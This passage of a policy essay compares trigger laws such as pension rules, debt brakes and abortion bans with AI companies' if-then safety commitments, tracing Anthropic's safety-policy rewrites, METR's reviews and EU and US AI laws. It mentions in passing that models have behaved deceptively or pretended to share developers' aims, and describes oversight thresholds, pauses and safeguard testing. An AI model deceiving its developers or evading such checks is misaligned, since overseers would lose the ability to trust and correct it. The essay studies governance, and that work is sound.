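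Weaver nevertheless counts the episode as a sign of resilience, and the table supports that view, because pensioners did face cuts. He attributes the resilience to the five parties that designed the system in the 1990s. They kept a joint working group after the reform passed, and all five continued to support the system, so pensioners angry about the cuts could not punish one of these parties by voting for another.

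Germany had no such agreement when it passed an automatic pension adjustment in 1997. The Social Democrats had refused to take part, and they abolished the adjustment after winning the 1998 election. Once in office, they found they needed something similar and introduced their own version in 2004. Spain enacted an automatic rule in 2013 without broad support and suspended it in 2019, after pensioners protested and the government changed. De Tavernier concludes that a bare majority is a poor foundation for such a rule, and that large, infrequent adjustments attract more resistance than small yearly ones.

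### Two constitutional debt brakes

Germany protected its limit on borrowing much more strongly, by putting it in the constitution. The "debt brake" of 2009 limited the federal government's deficit, adjusted for the economic cycle, to 0.35 percent of GDP. A majority of all members of the Bundestag, the lower house, could suspend the limit in a natural disaster or an emergency beyond the state's control, but they had to adopt a repayment plan. Changing the limit takes a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

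The Bundestag suspended the brake for the pandemic in 2020 and kept it suspended through 2022. In early 2022 a new government had €60 billion of pandemic borrowing authority left over. It moved it into a climate fund for use in later years by changing the 2021 budget after the year had ended. Opposition members challenged this in the Federal Constitutional Court.

On November 15, 2023, the court declared the transfer void. It found that the government had not shown how climate spending responded to the pandemic, and that a government must use emergency borrowing in the year of the emergency. The Foundation for the Rights of Future Generations' *Dossier on the Judgment of the Federal Constitutional Court* (2025) praises the judgment for protecting young people from debt. The government first responded by declaring an emergency for 2023 as well, with six weeks of the year left. A year later,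 the coalition broke up over whether to suspend the debt brake again.

The brake's opponents got a chance to loosen it after the election of February 2025, when American support for Europe's defence was in doubt. The parties that wanted to borrow more would not have the two-thirds majority needed to amend the brake in the incoming Bundestag, so they recalled the outgoing one, which passed the amendment with 24 votes to spare. RANE (2025) notes that the conservatives, who had won the election, needed the votes of the Social Democrats and Greens. Defence spending above 1 percent of GDP no longer counts towards the limit, and the states may now run deficits of up to 0.35 percent of GDP, according to the Rosa Luxemburg Foundation. The amendment also created a €500 billion infrastructure fund outside the limit. Without the amendment, the brake would have allowed the government to borrow only about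 €35.5 billion in 2026.

A further reform of the debt brake is under discussion. In July 2026, n-tv's *Kommission zur Reform der Schuldenbremse kann sich offenbar nicht einigen* (2026) reported that the government's expert commission could not agree and had three rival proposals. In *How the debt brake could be developed further*, the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, accepts the extra borrowing as temporary but warns that an unlimited exemption for defence does not safeguard sound finances in the long run.

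Switzerland's debt brake has lasted better. About 85 percent of voters approved it in 2001, and it has applied since 2003. It limits each year's spending to expected revenue, adjusted for the economic cycle. The government records any overspending in an account. If the accumulated amount exceeds 6 percent of yearly spending, the government has three years to bring it back below that level. Federal debt fell from about 124 billion francs in 2003 to about 97 billion in 2019.

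Switzerland also had to relax its debt brake. Revenue fell short in the first year, so parliament gave itself until 2007 to close the gap. During the pandemic, it approved about 30 billion francs of extraordinary spending, which the brake allows if a majority of all members in each chamber agrees. The money normally has to be recovered within six years, but parliament extended the deadline to 2035. So the Swiss used their emergency procedure and then loosened its terms, whereas the Germans eventually exempted whole categories of spending. Part of the difference may be luck, since Swiss revenue often exceeded the forecasts after 2005 and complying with the brake required little sacrifice for years.

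### The abortion bans that took effect

The American abortion bans are the clearest example of trigger laws that took effect and held. The Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* on June 24, 2022. Of the 13 state bans written for that ruling, seven took effect the same day, in Arkansas, Kentucky, Louisiana, Missouri, Oklahoma, South Dakota and Utah. Mississippi's followed on July 7 and Wyoming's on July 27. The bans in Idaho, Tennessee and Texas took effect on August 25, after a 30-day wait.

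Courts blocked five of the 13 bans outright. Those in Kentucky and Louisiana were enforceable again by early August. Utah's lasted three days before a judge suspended it, and the state's supreme court kept it suspended in 2024. Judges blocked Wyoming's ban on the day it began and North Dakota's a day before it was due to start. At the end of 2022, ten of the 13 were in force, though a federal judge had limited Idaho's in medical emergencies.

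No legislature tried to stop its own abortion ban. The bans in South Dakota, Louisiana, Mississippi and North Dakota dated from 2005 to 2007 and had gone unused for about 15 years. They had no effect while *Roe* stood, so there was little reason to fight them. The overrides came from state constitutions, sometimes from clauses written for another purpose. In Wyoming, the challengers relied on a right to make one's own health care decisions, which voters had added in 2012 to protest the Affordable Care Act. The drafter of an AI law should expect companies to search constitutions just as widely for grounds to challenge it.

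### Who pays on the day

These cases suggest several possible reasons why some rules last. The table compares them. Even an "ordinary law" usually needs 60 votes in the US Senate.

| Rule | Who bears the cost on the day | Does the enacting majority still govern? | Needed for an override | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medicare board | Doctors, insurers and other providers | No | Ordinary law | Repealed before firing |
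| Doctors' fee formula | Doctors | At times | Ordinary law | Overridden 17 times, then repealed |
| Colorado AI Act | Companies that make or use AI | Yes | Ordinary law | Replaced before it began |
| EU high-risk AI rules | Companies that make or use AI | Partly | Ordinary EU law | Postponed by 12 to 16 months |
| Swedish pension balancing | Pensioners | Yes, five parties | Ordinary law | Softened, then carried out |
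| German debt brake | Ministries and those they fund | Partly | Two-thirds of both chambers to amend | Suspended for four years, later amended |
| Swiss debt brake | Ministries and those they fund | Voters decide | Majority of voters and cantons to amend | Held, with longer repayment |
| Abortion bans | Women seeking abortions, clinics | Mostly | Ordinary law | Ten of 13 in force after six months |

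The number of votes needed to override a trigger does not reliably predict whether legislators will override it. Sweden's parliament could have cancelled the pension cut by an ordinary majority but only spread it out, while Germany amended its debt brake with two-thirds majorities in both chambers. The two-thirds requirement did affect how German governments behaved. For years they lacked the votes to amend the brake, so they interpreted its emergency clause broadly and moved money between funds until the court stopped them.

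A trigger is more likely to survive if the majority that enacted it still governs, as the history of German pensions shows. But a majority can lose its enthusiasm while in office. Colorado replaced its AI Act even though Democrats controlled the state's government the whole time. The same governor signed both laws, and CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* lists Robert Rodriguez, a sponsor of the original, as a sponsor of the replacement. Legislators in the states with abortion bans, unlike Colorado's, wanted the response itself, so the trigger firing was what they had been waiting for.

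Whether a trigger survives seems to depend most on whom it harms. The two Medicare rules and the two AI laws put the cost on professions or companies with lobbyists, and spread the benefit over taxpayers or consumers who hardly knew the rules existed. All four were repealed, replaced or postponed. Many women would need abortions, but they did not know in advance who they would be, and the clinics that served them had few allies in those legislatures. Swedish pensioners are the main exception. They are numerous and well organised, but the cut to their pensions survived because the five parties shared the blame and it was only 3 percent in the first year.

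These are eight well-known cases, and several explanations fit each one, so they are not conclusive. They do suggest that an AI suspension would be fairly hard to keep in force. A few wealthy companies would bear much of the cost, and the hospitals and banks that use their agents would soon join them in asking for relief. Most of the people the suspension protected would never know it. In that respect, an AI trigger law looks more like the doctors' formula than the abortion bans.

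### Protection and its limits

Putting a trigger in a constitution makes it much harder to remove, but someone still has to enforce it. In Germany, a quarter of the Bundestag's members can ask the Constitutional Court to review a law, so the opposition could bring its case at once. In the US, plaintiffs normally have to show that they were personally harmed. If Congress cancelled an AI suspension, it is unclear who could sue, even if the suspension were part of the Constitution. Amending the US Constitution also requires two-thirds of both chambers and three-quarters of the states, and anyone with that much support could pass the suspension directly.

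A supermajority rule in an ordinary statute is easier to enact but weaker. The House disabled the Medicare board's rules with a routine vote, and the Congressional Research Service has significant doubts about whether those rules could have restrained either chamber. Such a rule works best when members want to keep it for other purposes. Senators of both parties have kept the 60-vote requirement for most bills because each party expects to be in the minority again. That requirement would protect an AI trigger law even if the law had no supermajority clause of its own.

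A treaty involves other governments, which may still support a trigger after one government has changed its mind. Germany has loosened its national debt rule, but the Bundesbank's *Public finances* (2026) points out that EU rules impose tighter requirements than the extended debt brake. The EU rules may not constrain Germany in practice, since no country has ever paid an EU fine for an excessive deficit. American courts apply a later statute even when it conflicts with an earlier treaty, and presidents have withdrawn from treaties without asking the Senate. A treaty would therefore discourage an override mainly through how other countries might respond. If two countries had each promised to suspend a class of AI agents after a serious incident, the first to cancel its suspension would free the other to do the same.

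The political scientist Eric Patashnik finds in *Reforms at Risk* (2008) that reforms last when people and firms reorganise their affairs around them and would lose from a reversal. Airline deregulation in the US lasted partly because new airlines grew up under it and some of the old ones disappeared. A dormant trigger law is unlikely to create such supporters because it does nothing until it fires, so its drafter would have to give someone a stake beforehand. For example, the act could require hospitals to keep a fallback for their AI agents. The companies that sell the fallbacks would then want the law to survive, and suspending the agents would disrupt hospitals less. But those companies would probably defend the fallback requirement more eagerly than the provision that suspends the agents, and a legislature could repeal that provision while keeping the requirement.

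### May a legislature bind its successors?

The most direct protection would be a clause requiring, say, a two-thirds vote in each chamber of Congress to repeal the law. Lawyers call this *entrenchment*, and the traditional view is that an ordinary statute cannot do it. In *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810), the Supreme Court accepted that one legislature cannot limit the next one's powers over general legislation. It repeated in *Dorsey v. United States* (2012) that a later Congress remains free to repeal or change an earlier one's laws.

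Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule dispute this answer in *Legislative Entrenchment: A Reappraisal* (2002). They find no clause in the US Constitution that forbids entrenchment, and they argue that legislatures regularly bind their successors in other ways, such as by selling land, borrowing for 30 years or signing contracts. *Fletcher* itself is an example, since the Court did not let Georgia take back land that an earlier, bribed legislature had sold. If all this is allowed, Posner and Vermeule see no reason to forbid a legislature to protect a statute directly. Much like Kamin on triggers, they answer the complaint that the dead should not rule the living by arguing that every lasting law has this effect.

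John Roberts (a law professor, not the Chief Justice) and Erwin Chemerinsky responded in *Entrenchment of Ordinary Legislation* (2003) that Congress may not add supermajority requirements by statute, because the Constitution lists the few decisions that need a supermajority and leaves the rest to majorities. They also fear that a party could lose an election and spend its last weeks in office locking in its programme.

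John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport object on narrower grounds in *Symmetric Entrenchment* (2003). They think a rule should be allowed to require a supermajority for its repeal, as constitutional amendments do, but only if a supermajority also adopted it. Under their principle, 51 senators could not pass an AI suspension that takes 67 to repeal.

Much of the dispute is about whether making a decision expensive to reverse is the same kind of act as making it unlawful to reverse. During the savings and loan crisis, regulators promised healthy institutions favourable accounting treatment if they took over failing ones, and in 1989 Congress ended that treatment. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the government had broken its contracts and owed damages, but the new law stood. An entrenchment clause would prevent a later Congress from changing the law at all, which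 is a larger step than Posner and Vermeule's comparison suggests. Their proposal also depends on courts striking down a current majority's repeal to uphold an earlier majority's law, which American courts have shown no willingness to do.

The democratic objection is especially strong for AI. Legislators in 2027 would be making rules for systems they have not seen, and voters in 2032 may have good reasons to want different rules. They may have learned that the suspended agents were harmless, or that hospitals can no longer run safely without them. The opposing flood-plain argument is that companies will not prepare for a suspension they expect a later majority to cancel.

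A drafter could meet both concerns by slowing an override down instead of forbidding it. Sweden's parliament, for example, can amend the constitution by simple majority if it votes twice with an election in between. A vote on an AI suspension could not wait for an election, but the act could require two votes ten days apart, on a bill that contains nothing else. Requiring a separate bill would have stopped Congress from hiding its overrides of the doctors' formula in the defence budget. A determined majority could still repeal the two-vote rule along with the suspension, but it would have to do so openly.

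## What happened to AI companies' if-then commitments

Several AI companies already have triggers in their safety policies, which are not laws and which the companies can rewrite whenever they like. These policies center on if-then commitments. If a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the company will delay the model if they are not. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank.

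His main example is a model that could talk a novice through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon. A company with such a model would have to reliably stop even determined users from getting this advice. It would also have to guard the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, well enough that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal them. If it could not do both, it should not deploy or even store the model. In practice, it would probably have to pause development when the first warning signs appeared.

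Nobody can test for this capability directly, because that would mean asking novices to build and release a real weapon. Companies therefore use easier tests, such as questions about biology. A model that fails an easy test is probably far from having the capability, but a model that passes may or may not have it.

Karnofsky hoped that companies would use voluntary commitments to find out which tests and safeguards were practical, and that regulators could then build on the results. He also saw the commitments as a compromise between people who expect dangerous models soon and people who expect them late or never, since the second group would expect to give up little. His hope for companies and regulators partly came true. Eleven other companies followed Anthropic in adopting such a framework, and laws in California, New York and the EU now require one.

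### Anthropic's first trigger

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. ASL-2 applied to the models of the time, and ASL-3 to models that could substantially raise the risk of a catastrophe, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic left higher levels largely undefined. Under the policy, the company would pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach a level whose safeguards were not ready.

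The ASL-3 trigger fired in May 2025, when Anthropic could no longer make a strong case that the biological risk from its models was low. The company activated the safeguards without waiting for proof that the risk was high. They included tighter security and classifiers, programs that screen users' questions and the model's answers for dangerous content. In announcing the 2026 version of the policy, Anthropic (2026) says the policy led it to develop better classifiers and that it could meet the standard at reasonable cost. This is the company's own assessment, but if it is right, a false alarm would have cost little, and Anthropic was right not to wait for proof.

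Even so, Anthropic had already begun to loosen its commitments, as the revision log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows. The 2023 version required stronger safeguards for any model that could copy itself and keep running without human help. In October 2024 Anthropic turned this threshold into a "checkpoint" that only prompted more testing, because it no longer thought the capability, at the level first set, called for ASL-3. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each level before reaching the level below. On May 14, 2025, in the same month that it activated ASL-3, it decided that the security safeguards did not have to stop sophisticated insiders. It explained that the few employees who could steal the weights did not change the risk much.

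Each of these changes has a plausible reason. But the company that stood to lose from the response also chose the threshold, decided whether its models had met it, and revised the response.

### The rewrite of February 2026

Version 3.0 of the policy, published on February 24, 2026, went much further.

| Subject | Before | Since February 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safeguards not ready in time | Pause development and deployment | No general duty to pause |
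| Existing ASL-3 safeguards | Required | Required, whatever rivals do |
| Security against theft by hostile states | Required at a higher level | Recommended to the whole industry |
| Model that can do an entry-level researcher's job | Written case that the risks are acceptable | Threshold removed |
| Reports on overall risk | No regular reports | Every three to six months, covering some unreleased models |

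Anthropic also promised a public "roadmap" of safety goals, which it describes as ambitious but not binding.

One reason Anthropic gave for the rewrite was that its tests could not show whether a model had passed a threshold, a situation it calls the "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most quick biology tests, so it cannot argue that the risk is low, but passing them does not show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

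Anthropic also objected that the policy did not bind its rivals. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

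The third reason was that governments had not acted. Anthropic had planned to press companies and governments for rules that applied to everyone each time a model crossed a threshold, which it expected to open what Kingdon calls a policy window. But an event can open a window only if people recognise it, and a model that may or may not have crossed a threshold is easy to ignore. Anthropic admits that its uncertainty weakened its case for wider action.

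Some of the stronger safeguards may also be impossible for any single company to implement. Anthropic cites a report in which RAND, a research organisation, calls its highest standard of security for model weights "currently not possible".

Anthropic has revised the policy four more times without restoring the commitment to pause. In April it clarified that it could still choose to pause, and allowed a trust that helps govern the company to request outside reviews. In May it changed the threshold for new kinds of biological weapon. In July it redefined the threshold for automated AI research and required that complete risk reports be shown to at least 200 employees, rather than to all staff with regular clearance.

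### A threshold that is expensive to declare

Another of Anthropic's justifications was that the old policy created a perverse incentive, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research centre GovAI. Reaching one of the higher thresholds would have required very costly safeguards or a pause, so the company had a strong reason not to declare that it had reached one.

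A decision from the same month shows how much these thresholds depended on judgement. On February 10, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold of being able to replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic (2026) concedes on its policy page that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later it removed the threshold, though by then it had done some of the work the threshold would have required by publishing a report on the model's potential for sabotage.

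Anthropic kept a higher threshold for automated research. One way to meet it is for AI to double the pace of AI progress. In Anthropic's illustration, developers normally triple both the computation they use and the efficiency of their methods each year, for a ninefold gain. At twice that pace, they would make two years' progress in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Someone must also judge whether automation, rather than more staff or chips, plausibly explains a substantial part of the doubling, and whether the trend is likely to accelerate further.

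*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts how this threshold worked in practice. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that progress had sped up by a factor of less than 2. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read the unredacted report and calculated from its figures that the factor was 1.97. In Anthropic's illustration, a factor of 2 gives an 81-fold gain and a factor of 1.97 gives a 76-fold gain, a difference far too small for anyone to measure. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe but had plausibly crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

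METR's own estimate of the acceleration, which came next, was again about 2, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In the same illustration, that range corresponds to yearly gains of 17-fold to 729-fold. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but not on this project, thought the threshold had already been crossed, as she wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

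On November 10, Anthropic declared in an amendment to its share sale prospectus that the threshold had been met. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models. In a document dated the previous day, it had said that its newest model did not meet the threshold, but called this assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy lets Anthropic act on a doubling that it expects but has not yet observed.

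The declaration triggered plans for security research, detailed logs of AI development, closer study of the models' behaviour and outside review of risk reports. Under the old policy, the nearest equivalent threshold would have required security that Anthropic did not expect to achieve in time. The company would therefore have had to pause, unless it used an exception for competition.

Anthropic had therefore dropped its commitment to pause less than nine months before it declared a threshold that could have required one. Critics can cite the timing as evidence that the company escaped the commitment just before it would have applied. Supporters can reply that the company was able to make the declaration only because the consequences had become bearable, and that under the old policy it might have argued that 1.97 fell short of the threshold of 2. The prospectus may also have influenced the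 declaration, since a company that misleads investors can face lawsuits.

### What each company may do if a rival goes ahead

Even Anthropic's 2023 policy had an escape clause in a footnote, and the company broadened it in 2024. OpenAI and Google DeepMind added their own escape clauses when they revised their frameworks in 2025.

| Policy | If a rival proceeds without adequate safeguards |
| --- | --- |
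| Anthropic, 2023 | It may loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe |
| Anthropic, 2024 | It may lower its safeguards if a rival passes, or is about to pass, one of its thresholds without equivalent ones |
| Anthropic, 2026 | It has no duty to delay, but keeps its ASL-3 safeguards |
| OpenAI, 2025 | It may lower its requirements if it confirms the rival's conduct, announces the change, does not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and stays more protective than the rival |
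| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Whether it adopts its planned safeguards may depend on whether others adopt similar ones |

OpenAI's clause has the most conditions, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them. Its requirement to stay more protective than a rival is also weak if that rival has hardly any safeguards. And each company can argue that it adds little to a risk others have already created, even when the total risk is large.

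Anthropic's current policy still requires it to delay in two situations. The first is when it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, and Anthropic has not yet matched their safeguards. Neither covers a close race against a careless competitor, which is when a delay would hurt Anthropic most and when the public might need it most.

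As Williams and Freund point out, the rewrite also changed the starting point. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could weaken them if rivals fell short. It now starts from weaker ones and strengthens them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. The weaker safeguards therefore apply when the evidence about rivals is unclear, which is the opposite of the default that trigger laws rely on.

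### Was the rewrite justified?

Critics see the change as a broken promise. They say that Anthropic let people believe the policy was binding, that some of them chose where to work partly for that reason, and that the company withdrew the commitment just as it was about to constrain what the company did. They argue that a commitment a company can delete whenever it becomes hard to keep was never much of a commitment. Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic and led the rewrite, accepts that the company was responsible for the impression of a binding promise, but he never thought that one company should stop while others continued.

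Williams and Freund were also rather negative at first, mainly because they thought that dropping the commitment to pause made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They became more favourable after considering the alternatives. If Anthropic had kept the commitment, it could have paused, which it believed would make it fall behind. Or it could have used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Williams and Freund prefer a company that admits its constraints to one that leaves in place a promise it will not honour. They also value the new risk reports because these cover internal models and explain why the company decided to proceed, though they note that Anthropic still largely assesses its own work.

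The two sides judge the new policy against different baselines. The critics compare it with what Anthropic had promised, while Williams and Freund compare it with what they thought Anthropic would have done, and they had already considered a pause unlikely. The ASL-3 safeguards show that the old policy could change the company's behaviour when compliance was not too burdensome, but they provide little evidence about whether it would have stopped training.

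The non-binding goals have had some effect too. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological safeguards, almost three months before the target date. But Anthropic had chosen that goal partly because it expected to reach it.

A more radical response is to apply if-then commitments retroactively. Companies would ask what threshold a sensible person would have written several years ago, and act as if they had committed to it. In 2020, for example, someone might have proposed a pause if an AI system behaved deceptively or only pretended to share its developers' aims. Models have since done things that at least look like this. Supporters conclude that companies should pause until safety researchers agree on the right safeguards and the companies have put them in place. They think a company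 should stop when a system looks potentially dangerous, even if it hasn't definitely met the threshold.

The argument is right that people easily get used to things that would once have alarmed them. Anthropic, for example, set a threshold for self-copying models in 2023 and downgraded it a year later. But people also learn, and some early thresholds were probably bad guesses about where the danger would begin. Anyone who invents a 2020 commitment today can also choose a threshold that models have already crossed. Thresholds written down at the time, along with the reasons for changing them, are better evidence.

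### A pause without a commitment

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced several delays that it described as voluntary. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the company had paused the general release of new models until it improved its classifiers, and had limited its own employees' use of one model. News reports disagree about what was delayed for six weeks. CyberScoop says it was the release, while Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026), quoting TechCrunch, says that Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January.

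So a company can pause without having promised to. This weakens the claim that Anthropic gave up all restraint in February, but the delay is a mild test of that restraint, because Anthropic chose its length and can end it at any time. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose on the news, so investors evidently did not expect the delay to cost much. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, although he wants legislation to slow it down.

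### What a law could fix

Several of these failures happened because the commitments were voluntary. Anthropic revised its policy eight times in less than three years, whereas a company can lobby to change a statute but can't revise it on its own. A law would also bind a company's domestic rivals, which would remove much of the case for escape clauses, except where foreign competitors are close behind. A company loses less by stopping if its rivals have to stop too, so it would have less reason to deny that it had reached a threshold.

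METR's reviews also show why an outside certifier would need a legal right to the evidence. METR had unusually good access to Anthropic, but only on terms the company accepted. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication of an earlier review, though it made no redactions to it (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). A regulator could demand such evidence but might still have to keep it secret, in which case the public would have to trust the regulator instead of the company.

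Measurement would remain a problem. If Congress had enacted Anthropic's doubling threshold, an agency would have had to act on an estimate somewhere between 1.3 and 3, and the company's lawyers would have challenged it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that the relevant capabilities are getting harder to measure. A statute also cannot produce safeguards that nobody yet knows how to build, so forbidding a model until they exist is in effect a ban with no known end.

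A law can, however, decide who has the burden of proof when a model's risk is uncertain. From October 2024, Anthropic's policy required it to make the case that a model was far enough from a threshold, instead of relying on fixed tests. If a law required the same and a regulator judged the case, the response would start whenever the developer failed to convince the regulator. That would mean few misses but many false alarms. Developers could probably tolerate the false alarms if the response were classifiers and better security, as in May 2025, but if it were a long pause in training, they would oppose the law as soon as it was proposed.

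## Trigger laws for dangerous AI, enacted and proposed

The European Union, California and New York have each passed a law for the most powerful AI models that applies above a compute threshold. Companies that cross the threshold have duties to test, publish and report. None of the three laws automatically stops a company from training or releasing a model.

| Law | Threshold | What crossing it requires | Who decides |
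| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 calculations, or designation by the European Commission | Test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | The developer notifies the Commission, which can also act on its own |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 calculations; the main duties apply above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new model, report serious incidents within 15 days | The developer does the counting; the attorney general can sue |
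| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as California's | Much the same, with 72 hours to report an incident | The developer, overseen by a new state office |

The EU and California laws already apply, and New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027.

### What the thresholds set off

The EU presumes that a model above its threshold poses a systemic risk. Article 52 of the AI Act gives a developer two weeks to notify the Commission that its model has crossed the threshold, or will, and lets it argue against the presumption. Under Article 51, the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. This is a sensible way to use a rough measure, because the number is easy to calculate and the company that knows the model best has to explain why the number is misleading.

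The table lists the duties that follow under *Article 55* of the EU AI Act. If these are not enough, the European Commission has a standing power under Article 93 to "request" that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is necessary and appropriate. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to use this power and to fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide yearly revenue. But the Commission calls informal dialogue with companies its first tool of choice.

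Article 93 also gives companies a way to avoid further action, similar to how Portugal avoided its deficit fine. If a developer promises to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the promise binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to settlements in EU competition cases and warns that by accepting vague promises, the Commission would show companies that it is unwilling to confront them. Christoph also describes the unit that oversees the most powerful models as small, and cites a recommendation to raise its staff to at least 160 by 2030.

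California's SB 53 relies on publicity. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the law's duties as disclosure and transparency, and Brookings says the state chose to gather evidence first so that later rules could build on it. One stronger provision requires a large developer to follow the safety framework it publishes, so if the developer promises there to pause above some threshold, the state can enforce that promise. But the developer can still rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore allows changes like Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite, which removed the company's general duty to pause.

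### A stop that companies apply to themselves

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice, comes closest to an automatic stop. Companies that sign it promise they "will only proceed" with developing, selling or using a model if they have determined that its risks are acceptable. To decide this, they define measurable tiers of capability for each main type of risk, including at least one tier that the model has not reached, and add a safety margin. If the risks are not acceptable, they must withhold, restrict or recall the model as necessary, improve the safeguards and assess it again.

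Before a model goes on sale, the code also requires its developer to list the foreseeable conditions under which the model's safety case would no longer hold. If one of those conditions occurs, the developer must update its report to the Commission. A regulator could turn the developer's own list into a set of triggers.

At present, though, the company chooses the tiers, certifies the result and can revise the framework. Anthropic signed the code in 2025 and dropped its general duty to pause the following year. Dropping the duty was probably compatible with the code, because a company can always conclude that its risks are acceptable, which is the code's weakness. Signing still has legal value because it helps a company show that it is complying with the AI Act. A company that does not sign, such as Meta, has to demonstrate compliance in another way.

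The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. They warned that hundreds of models could exceed the EU's compute threshold within a few years. That would be a nuisance if crossing the threshold only meant more paperwork, but a law that halted every such model would quickly become intolerable.

### Bills that went further

Some legislators have tried to forbid dangerous releases outright. California's SB 1047 would have banned releasing a covered model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or enabling critical harm, and would have required developers to be able to shut down a covered model completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous and that the bill might give the public a false sense of security.

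New York's legislature passed a similar ban in June 2025 as part of the RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after legislators had agreed to amendments that removed the ban and brought the act close to California's law. Both bans specified a condition and a response, but neither appointed anyone to certify the condition before a release. The developer would have judged the risk itself, and the state could have sued afterwards if it disagreed.

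Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025, but Congress has not enacted it. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme, and could not deploy a model unless they did. Those that did not comply would be fined at least $1 million a day. The condition is very easy to check, because it depends on whether the company has handed over the model. But the bill bans deployment only if the developer does not take part, so a model that did badly in the tests could still go on sale unless Congress passed another law.

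More recent federal proposals seem to favour disclosure. Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, reports that OpenAI's blueprint of June 2026 would write recent and pending state laws into federal law. A Republican and a Democrat in the House released a draft Great American AI Act the same week. Britain has a respected AI Security Institute that tests models, but the drafters of the EU code pointed out in 2025 that it had no regulation to enforce.

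### Laws that branch

Legislators who do not know what AI will do could write several responses in advance, with later events determining which one applies. Skladany's *Adaptive AI Laws* proposes this and borrows three devices for it. A *decision tree* gives a law different branches for different findings. If research finds that AI harms children's education, one branch restricts their access to it, and if research finds that it helps, another branch funds more of it in schools. A *sliding scale* strengthens the response as the measured effect increases. A *hard trigger* starts the whole response at a single threshold. For example, once models reach a set benchmark, a law could ban developers from training them on research into human weaknesses, such as herd behaviour.

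Sliding scales deserve more attention than they get, because they reduce the incentive to game a threshold. Suppose a law requires ten days of outside testing before release for each doubling of training computation above 10^25 calculations. A model trained with 10^26 is about 3.3 doublings above that, so it needs 33 days. Training it with 10 percent less computation would shorten the testing by a day and a half. If the law instead required 33 days at 10^26 and none below, the same reduction would eliminate all 33. Some responses, such as switching off a hospital's AI agent, do not come in degrees, though a law can vary how long the agent stays off and which functions it loses.

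Skladany leaves most of the difficult parts to later drafters. He would consider banning AI models from running robotic laboratories that make new biological agents "after a certain point", but he does not say what point, or who would decide that AI had reached it. He is relaxed about overrides because legislators could always amend the law as technology changed. This flexibility is meant to make the idea attractive, but Congress used the same flexibility 17 times to override the doctors' fee formula.

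He argues more convincingly that voluntary if-then commitments are insufficient, because they carry no penalties and let a private company decide what is safe enough. A law takes that decision away from the company only if someone else certifies that the condition has been met.

### Rules that wait until compliance is cheap

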